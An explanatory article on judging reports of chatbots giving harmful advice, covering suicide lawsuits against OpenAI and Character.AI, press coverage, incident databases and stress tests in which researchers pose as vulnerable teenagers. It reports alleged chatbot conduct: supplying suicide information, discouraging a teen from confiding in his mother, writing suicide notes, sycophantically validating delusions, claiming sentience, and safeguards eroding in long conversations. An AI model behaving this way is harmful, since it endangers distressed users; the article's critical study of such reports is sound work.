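# Reports of chatbots giving harmful advice, and how far they should affect the decision to use one

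## The kinds of report and the decision they bear on

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people have started using chatbots for homework, office work and search, and many also talk to them about their personal troubles. Some users have come to harm, and newspapers, plaintiffs and researchers have published accounts in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, went along with a delusion or gave other dangerous advice. A parent who reads such an account usually wants to know whether a child who already uses a chatbot should continue. Adults ask the same about themselves.

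Anyone thinking about suicide or self-harm, or worried about someone else, can call or text 988 in the United States or call Samaritans in the United Kingdom. For other countries, the international directory Find a Helpline lists local lines.

In a case from November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google, alleging that she had used the AI features of its search engine, on a school laptop, to plan a possible suicide. According to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), the school's monitoring software flagged a document, the school told her parents, and they intervened. The complaint describes a happy child with no history of mental illness. Google said that it was reviewing the claims and that its AI mode has safeguards against self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that the girl could keep going back to the AI mode. A parent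 who reads this story has only allegations and replies to work with, from a complaint that was days old when the story ran. Allegations in a lawsuit are also only one of several kinds of evidence, and headlines tend not to distinguish between them.

### Four kinds of evidence

The Google story is an incident report, meaning an account, usually from the press or a lawsuit, of a real person who came to harm after using a chatbot. If the account is accurate, it can show that a certain kind of failure is possible and how it unfolded in one case. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) traced 71 news articles about such cases to 36 separate events, so a parent who has seen ten headlines may have read about five families. Much of the coverage followed litigation, and only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned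 another possible explanation for the harm. The study had no count of chatbot users, so its percentages describe what the press covered and not how dangerous chatbots are.

A stress test doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. Researchers send a chatbot risky prompts, often while posing as a vulnerable user, and grade the replies to see how it responds to a particular kind of pressure. The "Fake Friend" test is a well-known example. Testers choose hard prompts because a test that every product passes doesn't reveal faults. Companies also run these tests in-house. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated model met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI selected those conversations because they were likely to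 draw out bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The results therefore don't mean that 9% of distressed users got a bad reply.

A company can use its own data to estimate how many people bring a crisis to its chatbot, which outsiders mostly cannot do. OpenAI estimated in the same document that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure measures exposure, the number of people or conversations in which harm could have occurred. It is not a count of people the chatbot harmed, because most of what it captures is distress that people brought with them. The company also decides what to count and what to publish. OpenAI cautions that small changes in method can change such figures considerably, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even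 an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Another kind of report is the collection of self-reported cases, in which researchers invite people who believe a chatbot harmed them or their relatives to come forward. These collections can show what the bad cases look like and which features recur. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered through its website. Clinically experienced raters found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 of them, or 55%. Because the sample consists of people who went to a support group's website to report harm, the figure can't be used to estimate what share of users become deluded. Nobody could verify the diagnoses either. The accounts also varied with who wrote them, and the share describing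 social isolation differed by 54 percentage points between people writing about themselves and people writing about someone else. Four of the accounts, all second-hand, described deaths by suicide. Morrin and colleagues call their findings preliminary signal detection, which seems right, and such a signal is a reason to investigate further.

Incident databases, like headlines, can mix these kinds of report. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built largely from news stories, for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 consisted of six individual cases, three safety tests, and three composite stories, one of which rested on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of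 suicidal thinking. When the researchers' software added up the people involved, the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all of it from two of the composite stories. The OECD's database produced 77 matches for 2025, of which three cases remained after the researchers removed composites and duplicates.

So a sixfold rise in entries, or a rise of several thousandfold in "harm", can be based on a handful of identifiable people. The true number may be larger, because most harm of this kind is private and never reaches a newspaper. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count blends how readily people report incidents, how many people use the product, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. Someone deciding whether a child should use a chatbot needs the last of these, which an incident count can't provide.

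### How a chatbot produces a reply

Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. To write a reply, the software feeds the conversation so far into the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The software then picks one at random, with more probable pieces more likely to be picked, adds it to the text, and repeats these steps until the reply is complete.

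Because of that draw, the same prompt can get different replies. Replies can also differ because earlier messages and any notes the product has stored from past chats change the input, and because companies revise their models every few months or so. Chung and colleagues cite studies in which replies to suicide-related prompts varied in whether they pointed to crisis help and how well they did it.

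Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to some prompt 1 time in 100, independently each time. A parent who tries the prompt five times has about a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a research team that tries it 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply. Both can accurately describe the same product, but neither a few safe replies nor a single alarming screenshot is enough to establish how often the chatbot gives dangerous ones.

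OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes two layers of safeguards in ChatGPT: training that teaches the model to withhold self-harm instructions and steer the user toward help, and separate programs called classifiers that check replies and block those that break the rules. Either layer can fail, and OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got through because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. Safeguards also differ between companies. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), which surveyed company policies as of February 2026, found that Google's Gemini tended to respond to a flagged prompt only by redirecting the user to crisis resources, while ChatGPT would also continue with calming exercises. Meta supplies safety filters that are optional for outside developers, so a test of a model through its API, the programming interface that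 developers use, may not match what a child would see in the consumer app.

These safeguards are less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. OpenAI said in August 2025 that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. For example, it said ChatGPT might correctly name a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company did not explain the mechanism in detail, but part of it is probably that each reply depends on all the text before it. After several hundred messages, most of that text is the conversation itself, with whatever tone and assumptions it has picked up. Some users also gradually weaken the safeguards on purpose.

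A question can also look harmless alone but alarming next to something the user wrote an hour or a week earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company addresses this with short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one chat to the next. It reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but doesn't give the rates before and after. The weakness OpenAI described in 2025 is therefore probably smaller now, though it is hard to tell from outside by how much. Most stress tests that consist of single prompts would miss this weakness anyway.

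Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. It comes at least partly from training, in which companies tune their models on human judgments of which replies are better. Saltz and Leibowicz note that this process favours agreeable replies. In most conversations the result is only irritating, but agreement can make things worse for someone who feels hopeless or has begun to believe that strangers are following them. A good therapist would instead acknowledge the pain and gently question the belief.

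Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The study had no comparison group of users who had not reported harm, however, and chatbots may well flatter people nearly as much during ordinary tasks such as writing a cover letter. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues leave open whether such messages prolong conversations or are just more likely to appear in long ones.

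### Three kinds of chatbot

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, help with many tasks. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI and Replika, play a friend, partner or fictional character. Purpose-built mental health chatbots, such as Woebot and Wysa, are meant to give psychological support, and their makers draw on psychological research. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved none of them to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder.

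Press coverage differs between kinds of chatbot, which is one reason not to read a report about one kind as a report about all three, as people often do. Of the 71 articles that Chung and colleagues gathered, 51 concerned ChatGPT, and most of those were about adults, while all ten about Character.AI involved minors. ChatGPT's large share is hard to interpret because it has by far the most users. Character.AI had far fewer, around 45 million a month in 2025, but it is popular with teenagers, and critics say its characters keep users engaged by agreeing with them.

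A product's label does not determine how people use it, however. Companionship was the most common reason for use in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, yet 68% of those accounts involved ChatGPT and only one named Replika. Moore, Kelly and Dvir, two psychologists and a psychiatrist who work with adolescents, observe in *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026) that most teenagers who seek such support from chatbots use general-purpose tools that nobody designed or validated for it. Their opening example, which is invented but which they say is very common, is a girl who lies awake at 2 a.m. over trouble with a friend, types to a chatbot for twenty minutes, calms down and sleeps. A parent would want to know about that use as well as the homework. In the Google case, the product was a search engine, which most parents would not place in any of the three kinds.

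### The adoption decision

The adoption decision here means the choice of whether a person will use a chatbot, for what purposes and under what conditions. There are many options between a ban and unrestricted use. A family might allow a general-purpose chatbot for schoolwork at the kitchen table and rule out companion chatbots. An adult who has had a psychotic episode might keep using a chatbot for spreadsheets and agree with a friend not to bring it theories that come to them late at night. Companies set some of the conditions. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, and Character.AI announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18. But Saltz and Leibowicz list age checks among the unsolved problems, because a child can often just enter a different birth date.

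Conditions also have to cover the ways a child can actually reach a chatbot. In the Google case, the girl's school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app but left the search engine open.

A report matters to this decision to the extent that it would move someone from one of these options to another. A frightening story about a companion chatbot may be a strong reason to keep a 13-year-old off companion chatbots but almost no reason to stop a 40-year-old from drafting emails with Claude. Judging how much a report matters involves several questions, and it helps to ask them in order, since there is little point in checking whether a company has fixed a fault before knowing what the fault was.

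1. If the report concerns a death or an injury, what does it establish about the chatbot's part in it?
2. If it concerns a test, what did the researchers measure, and how close were their prompts to anything this user would write?
3. How often does such harm occur in ordinary use, when nobody is testing?
4. Has the company fixed the fault, and who has checked?
5. What would this person lose by giving the chatbot up?
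6. How do other parents and adults weigh such reports, and where do they tend to go wrong?
7. Given all that, should this person use a chatbot, which one, for what, and on what terms?

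## Reading a report of a death or an injury

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and theirs is probably now the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot and a death. Most people who have heard of it know it from a headline. Before a headline reached them, his family, their lawyers and at least one newsroom had each decided what to leave out, so reviewing those choices helps before asking what the case establishes.

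### From the chat log to the headline

The Raines found the conversations only after Adam's death, when they searched his devices. Their lawyers write that ChatGPT's part would otherwise have stayed hidden, which is probably true. Other families must have missed such conversations because they couldn't unlock a phone or never thought to look. Families who look and find only homework have no harm to report. The cases that reach a lawyer therefore miss some deaths in which a chatbot did harm, and nearly all the deaths in which the person used one harmlessly. A log also covers only part of a person's life, and Adam's includes what he typed to ChatGPT but not what he said to his friends.

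The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) quotes a small selection of messages, chosen by the plaintiffs' lawyers from what they describe as thousands of chats. A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit, and nobody has tested its contents when newspapers get it. The plaintiffs, Matthew and Maria Raine, vouch from personal knowledge only for their own acts and experiences. They allege everything else, including what OpenAI's executives knew, "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but can't personally attest to it.

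One exchange from March 2025 shows how the lawyers choose what to quote. They print Adam's messages and ChatGPT's harmful reply at length, but replace ChatGPT's initial refusal with the bracketed note "Initially resists, providing crisis resources". The note is honest, and anyone who reads that far will see it, but a journalist can't quote the refusal itself because the lawyers didn't print it.

Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two firms representing the family, then publicized the case. Its press release, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), offered reporters the complaint, family photographs and an address for interview requests. It also included a statement by Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, that the death was "not an isolated incident" but the inevitable result of how the industry competes. That may be right, but one family's chat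 logs are not enough to establish it.

Journalists work quickly from this material and sometimes omit or change details. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* properly attributes its headline, but its opening paragraph gives the gravest allegations and omits the crisis referrals (replies that point a user to a helpline or other human help) that the lawyers also record. In their account of Adam's last days, the lawyers write that ChatGPT offered to help him with a suicide note, but 404 Media writes that it helped him write the first draft. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quoted a sentence in which the lawyers contrast ChatGPT with a trusted human who might have urged Adam to get professional help. That sentence concerns a single exchange in late 2024, but in the newspaper it reads like a description of the whole seven months.

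Each retelling after that can add an error or drop a qualification. *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), from the legal news service MLex, puts the death in 2024, a year too early. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, makes a more serious error. Its AI-generated summary correctly describes seven lawsuits that allege ChatGPT contributed to suicides. A few lines below, the explanation of why the monitor lists the matter describes use of ChatGPT as "directly linked to multiple suicides and mental health crises", with no new evidence for the stronger claim.

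Research papers repeat such claims too. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) write in the introduction to *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* that recent cases "have linked sustained chatbot interactions to fatal outcomes", citing a 17-year-old whose family is also suing OpenAI. Journal readers could easily mistake that sentence for a research finding. Databases can also make one case look like several. The AI Incident Database lists even OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit as another report on the same death.

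The company's reply usually comes last, and many people who saw the first headline never see it. In the Raine case, the reply came three months after the first headline.

### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's answer

According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and anxiety, and in December he mentioned suicide. The Raines allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him information about methods, that he made several attempts in March and April after such conversations, and that when he considered telling his mother how bad things were, ChatGPT advised against it. By March, they say, he was using it for nearly four hours a day. They sued for wrongful death, negligence and product liability, the law that holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods.

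As part of their case against OpenAI, the Raine family allege that the company already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

According to the same document, ChatGPT often encouraged Adam to seek help. When he wrote that he was going to end his life that night, it answered each message, in the lawyers' words, "with gentle suggestions to reach out for help, followed by continued engagement". Elsewhere the lawyers mention "perfunctory crisis resources" and replies that urged him to get medical attention. They argue that these referrals were ineffective because the conversation continued and the harmful replies resumed, in one case after only one more message from Adam.

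OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it, and that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. MLex adds that, according to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. The company also blamed misuse. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI's terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm. That argument may carry weight in court, but it is hard to see how it helps a parent, since a distressed teenager is very unlikely to be guided by terms of use.

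The two accounts contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. The complaint quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so nobody disputes that his troubles began before ChatGPT existed. A chatbot can also point someone to a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI described much the same pattern on the day the Raines sued, when it publicly admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

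Both sides cite counts that can mislead. The Raines' lawyers report 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, six times as many. However, a chatbot's replies are usually much longer than a user's messages, and a crisis referral will often contain the word "suicide", so some of the 1,275 mentions are probably the same referrals that OpenAI counts in its own favour. OpenAI's figure of "more than 100" referrals is less impressive when compared with the lawyers' count, since 100 referrals would be roughly one for every two times Adam mentioned suicide. Neither count shows what ChatGPT wrote in the next message, which matters more than either number.

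The full transcripts would settle some of this. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the Raines had used "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December it added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. OpenAI's complaint is fair, because a plaintiff's excerpts are always selective, but the company is also being selective when it quotes a total from sealed transcripts. When PolitiFact asked J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, about the company's position, he called the attempt to shift liability disingenuous and pointed out that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to.

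As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), a ruling on a petition to coordinate the lawsuits, placed the case in a single proceeding with similar suits against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, relays the plaintiffs' breakdown of eight of the suits, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The post includes a warning that the breakdown comes from a partisan document.

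Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. Swift expects the litigation to last for years. In August the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There were 33 suits on 1 December, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

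Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, after Florida had sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they include suicides among their examples of harm. They share the same outside lawyers, and long passages in their complaints are identical, so the filings are closer to one repeated argument than to eight independent investigations. The private suits are more independent, since each concerns a different person and a different chat log. But publicity and law firms' recruiting also affect how many families come forward and when, so a rise from 12 suits to 33 doesn't mean that chatbots became nearly three times as dangerous.

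Even a verdict may not establish what ChatGPT did to Adam Raine, which is what a parent wants to know. According to The San Francisco Focal, a central dispute in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would mean the stricter rules of product liability don't apply. The company could win a large part of the case on that point alone.

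### The Belgian case and the Character.AI lawsuits

The first widely reported death came two years before Adam's. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties, a father of two who had become intensely anxious about climate change, had died by suicide after about six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a character on the app Chai. His widow gave the newspaper the chat logs and believed that he would still be alive without the chatbot. There was no lawsuit, so the public knows the case mainly through the excerpts that one newspaper printed. The case is reasonable evidence that a companion chatbot of early 2023 could go along with a user's talk of dying. There is little evidence beyond his widow's judgment that he would otherwise have lived, though she knew him far better than anyone else who has written about the case.

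Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. News reports at the time said he had withdrawn from friends and hobbies and had seen a therapist. They also described an earlier exchange in which the character urged him not to hurt himself. The last exchange before his death does not mention suicide openly, so its importance depends on how Setzer, who was attached to the character, understood it, and that can't be known from the log.

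Character.AI's defence was largely legal. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a slide presentation on these cases, reproduces its core arguments: that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech, that product liability law doesn't cover a service or intangible ideas, and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty that the company had breached. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The ruling was legally significant, and headlines treated it as a breakthrough, but Conway made no finding on whether the chatbot had caused anything. At that stage a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true and decide only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

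In the Texas lawsuit of December 2024, which involved no death, two families alleged that Character.AI had exposed an 11-year-old girl to sexualised conversations. They also alleged that its characters had talked to a 17-year-old autistic boy about self-harm and, when he complained about limits on his screen time, expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. This may be the more useful case for many parents to read, because it concerns what the product would say to a child and depends much less on why someone died.

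In January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The filings did not disclose the terms. A settlement is weak evidence that the company was at fault or that the plaintiffs doubted their case. Companies settle to avoid the cost of a trial, the publicity and the disclosure of internal documents, and families settle to avoid reliving a death in public. The main effect of these settlements is that no jury will hear the evidence in those cases.

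### Did the chatbot cause the death?

"Caused" can mean several quite distinct things, and asking what would have had to be different for the person to live helps to tell them apart.

- The chatbot caused the death if the person would have lived had there been no chatbot.
- It contributed if it made the death more likely, or brought it forward, alongside other things such as illness, bullying or grief.
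- It failed to prevent the death if removing the chatbot would have changed nothing but a better reply, or an alert to someone, might have saved the person.
- It merely accompanied the death if neither its absence nor a better reply would have mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes the death of a 29-year-old woman who had written to ChatGPT about suicide. Her mother wrote about it in the New York Times. ChatGPT did not encourage her, but it did not alert anyone either, which a human therapist would have had to do. This looks like a failure to prevent a death, so it would be wrong to list it as a death that ChatGPT caused. It would also be wrong to dismiss it, because the failure matters a great deal to anyone who was counting on the chatbot to raise an alarm.

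A court deciding whether a chatbot's design was defective compares it with a safer chatbot, while a parent deciding whether a child should use it compares it with no chatbot, or with the same chatbot on stricter terms. OpenAI could therefore deserve to lose a case over a missing alert even if the child was no worse off with ChatGPT than without it. It could also deserve to win a case even if the child was worse off with ChatGPT.

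In a California negligence case, the defendant's conduct doesn't have to be the sole cause of the harm. The jury decides whether it was more likely than not a substantial factor. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts would therefore not clear OpenAI by themselves. They shouldn't reassure a parent much either, because the safeguards are meant to protect teenagers who already have such thoughts.

It is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused the harm in a single case, because distress itself leads people to use chatbots. A chatbot is free, available at 3 a.m. and has no waiting list, and many teenagers like it because it won't phone their parents. Zhu and colleagues, who analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities about AI risks and chatbot addiction, describe one user whose year of dependence developed amid isolation and personal troubles. Other users found the conversations comforting.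 People who join a forum about chatbot addiction are hardly typical users, but it is believable that the distress came first. Callers to crisis lines also die by suicide more often than other people, but nobody concludes that the calls cause the deaths.

Heavy use before a death fits more than one explanation. In the Raine complaint, Adam's hours on ChatGPT rise as his condition worsens. The conversations may have been making him worse, he may have had more to say because he was getting worse, or both may have been happening. The last seems to me the most natural reading of a log like his, but a graph of hours per day could not prove it.

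The content of a log is better evidence of the chatbot's role than its timing. Wade-Scott points out that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to, but for anyone who uses a chatbot every day, the last conversation will nearly always fall within the last day of life, whatever was in it. The content can show who raised the subject of suicide, whether the chatbot supplied information the person didn't have, whether it argued for or against telling someone, and whether the person's plans changed after a reply. The Raines' most serious allegation is that Adam acted on information ChatGPT had given him, came back to discuss it, and received more. If the full transcripts confirm this, "merely accompanied" is no longer a plausible description of ChatGPT's role.

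But not everything in a log is strong evidence. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his father is among the plaintiffs in San Francisco. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father points out that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Those words might come up that often in any long conversation about Stoic philosophy. The family also alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. That allegation bears much more directly on what the chatbot did. Even a complete log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

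### How many deaths would involve a chatbot user anyway?

Some stories include no chat log and report only that a teenager who died had been using a chatbot. That fact alone is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed, because many teenagers who die by suicide would have used one even if chatbots had no effect. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded about 1,950 suicides among 14- to 18-year-olds in 2021, or 9 per 100,000. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so it can't have affected that number. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily.

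Now suppose that chatbots have no effect on suicide whatsoever, and that the yearly number of deaths is still about the same. The share of chatbot users among the teenagers who die should then be about the same as among teenagers in general:

1,950 × 0.64 ≈ 1,250 deaths a year

Nearly 600 of those teenagers would have been daily users. The two sources don't cover exactly the same ages, and the true figures will have changed since, but the conclusion doesn't depend on exact numbers. Even if chatbots were entirely harmless, more than three American teenagers a day would die by suicide after having used one.

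This undermines any story whose only evidence is that the person used a chatbot, however recently or heavily, but not one that rests on what the chatbot wrote. It also isn't evidence that chatbots are safe, because a real effect could easily go unnoticed in these numbers. If chatbots raised the risk among teenage users by 5%, there would be about 60 more deaths a year. A yearly total of 1,950 typically varies by about 44 in either direction through chance alone (roughly the square root of the total), and other causes move it further, so nobody could detect the extra 60 deaths in the national figures.

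If 80% of the teenagers who died had used chatbots, instead of 64%, that would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't prove harm, since troubled teenagers may use chatbots more. Comparing 33 lawsuits with 1,250 deaths doesn't show that the problem is tiny either, because most families never search the logs, and few of those who do will sue.

### What 185 accounts add to single cases

One way to avoid relying on a single case is to collect many. Morrin and colleagues, most of them at King's College London, did this with 237 responses that the Human Line Project, a support group, received between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they kept 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Only 13 of the 185 concerned someone under 18, so parents of teenagers can learn little from the collection.

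The form for second-hand accounts included the question "What is the type of harm caused?" The question is natural for a support group, but it presupposes that the chatbot caused the harm. People who thought otherwise would have had little reason to fill in the form.

Pairs of raters read each account, and a third rater settled disagreements. The pairs agreed 71% of the time on whether delusions were present. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by luck, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement, so kappa is (0.71 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.52. Morrin and colleagues call this moderate, and suggest that short accounts written from memory often didn't show how firmly someone held a belief. The figure of 55.1% with delusions might have been somewhat different with other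 raters. Kappa was lower, at 0.44, for whether the chatbot had encouraged harm, which is closer to what a worried parent wants to know. The raters agreed perfectly on the four deaths by suicide, but this shows only that they agreed the accounts described deaths, not that they agreed on the causes.

The study is more useful for its patterns. In about half of the accounts with delusions, the chatbot had reportedly validated the belief. Among the 64 accounts that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, which fits the idea that trouble builds up slowly. Dated cases clustered in the middle of 2025, just after OpenAI had extended ChatGPT's memory across chats and released an update that it admitted was excessively sycophantic. Morrin and colleagues note the timing, but say that growing use of chatbots might explain the cluster instead. They warn against inferring prevalence or cause from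 their figures. A third of the 185 accounts mentioned an earlier mental illness, so the study can't rule out that distress came before the chatbot use.

### Why the manner of reporting matters

Researchers worried about press coverage of suicide long before chatbots, because it can lead to more suicides. This is called the Werther effect, after a 1774 Goethe novel that some people blamed for a wave of imitations. A 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ* by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the press reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by about 30%. The researchers found no clear overall effect from coverage of people who weren't famous, though they couldn't rule one out for some kinds of story. Some coverage may have the opposite effect. An Austrian study by some of the same researchers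 associated stories of people who had got through a suicidal crisis with fewer suicides afterwards.

The World Health Organization's guidelines for journalists, updated in 2023, follow from this research. They advise against describing the method, printing suicide notes, using sensational headlines or attributing a death to a single cause. They recommend including information on where to get help and stories about coping. These rules are unusually hard to follow in chatbot cases, because the newsworthy part is often a transcript, which may contain the method and the final messages and make it easy to blame the chatbot alone.

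News outlets seem to follow the easy advice to print a crisis line with their stories, as the Los Angeles Times, 404 Media and KQED all did. They are worse at following the advice not to blame a suicide on a single cause. The articles that Chung and colleagues studied rarely mentioned any explanation besides the chatbot. This misleads readers about chatbots, and it may also do harm by making suicide look like a simple reaction to one thing.

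Parents can follow the guidelines for journalists too. Sending a struggling teenager screenshots from a lawsuit as a warning could expose them to the details that journalists are supposed to leave out. Asking them directly about thoughts of suicide is much safer than it feels, since reviews of the research have not found that the question gives people the idea.

### Questions to ask of such a story

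1. Who is making the claim: a family, a lawyer, a company, a journalist or a court? If a judge has "let the case proceed", has anyone yet ruled on the facts?
2. Does the story quote the chat log, or does it report only that the person used a chatbot?
3. If it quotes the log, who chose the excerpts, and what did the chatbot write just before and after them?
4. Did the chatbot supply information, encourage the person or discourage them from telling someone, or did it fail to raise an alarm?
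5. What else was going on in the person's life, and does the story mention it?
6. Has the company replied, and does its reply dispute what the chatbot wrote or only who is legally responsible?
7. Which product was it, in which year, and how does the person in the story resemble the one who might use it now?

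## Reading a test in which researchers pose as users

In a lawsuit over a death, the two sides argue over chat logs that the public mostly can't read, and nobody can find out how the person would have fared without the chatbot. A test in which researchers pose as users avoids the first problem, because the researchers keep every reply and can repeat the conversation. But the result depends heavily on choices the researchers made before sending the first message, and headlines usually leave those choices out.

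Two studies of closely related models show how much researchers' choices can affect the result. In *Fake Friend*, an August 2025 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, researchers rated 53% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as harmful. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.47% for GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the same model. The first figure is more than a hundred times the second, and it is hard to believe that the smaller model was that much safer.

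### How the Center tested ChatGPT

The Center is a campaign group that presses governments to regulate online platforms. Its researchers ran two tests. In the first, they opened free accounts in the ChatGPT app as three invented 13-year-olds and held screen-recorded conversations of up to two hours. Bridget is depressed and has suicidal thoughts, Sophie is fixated on losing weight, and Brad wants to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Each had a fixed list of 20 questions. In these conversations, ChatGPT wrote Bridget the suicide notes that appalled the Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, more than anything else. In the second test, the researchers sent all 60 questions to GPT-4o through the API, 20 times each, and got 1,200 answers. The 53% comes entirely from this second test.

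The second test used the API, which has no teenage accounts, so it made little use of the personas Bridget, Sophie and Brad. One of the 60 questions gives an age of 13 and a few mention school or parents, but most could have come from an adult. The 53% therefore doesn't measure how ChatGPT answers when it has clear signs that the user is a child. Such signs may not have helped much in the app. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in the Associated Press story *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* that ChatGPT appeared to ignore one persona's date of birth.

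Safeguards exist largely for children like Bridget, who has no friends and no adult to confide in, so it makes sense to test them with a user like her. The results then apply to users like her, and not necessarily to others. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a chatbot's behaviour depends on the invented user. A language model played 30 different users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and the researchers scored each chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Among simulated users with a mental disorder, scores were highest for those with symptoms of psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Scores were significantly lower still when the user was a healthy adult who made the same kinds of request.

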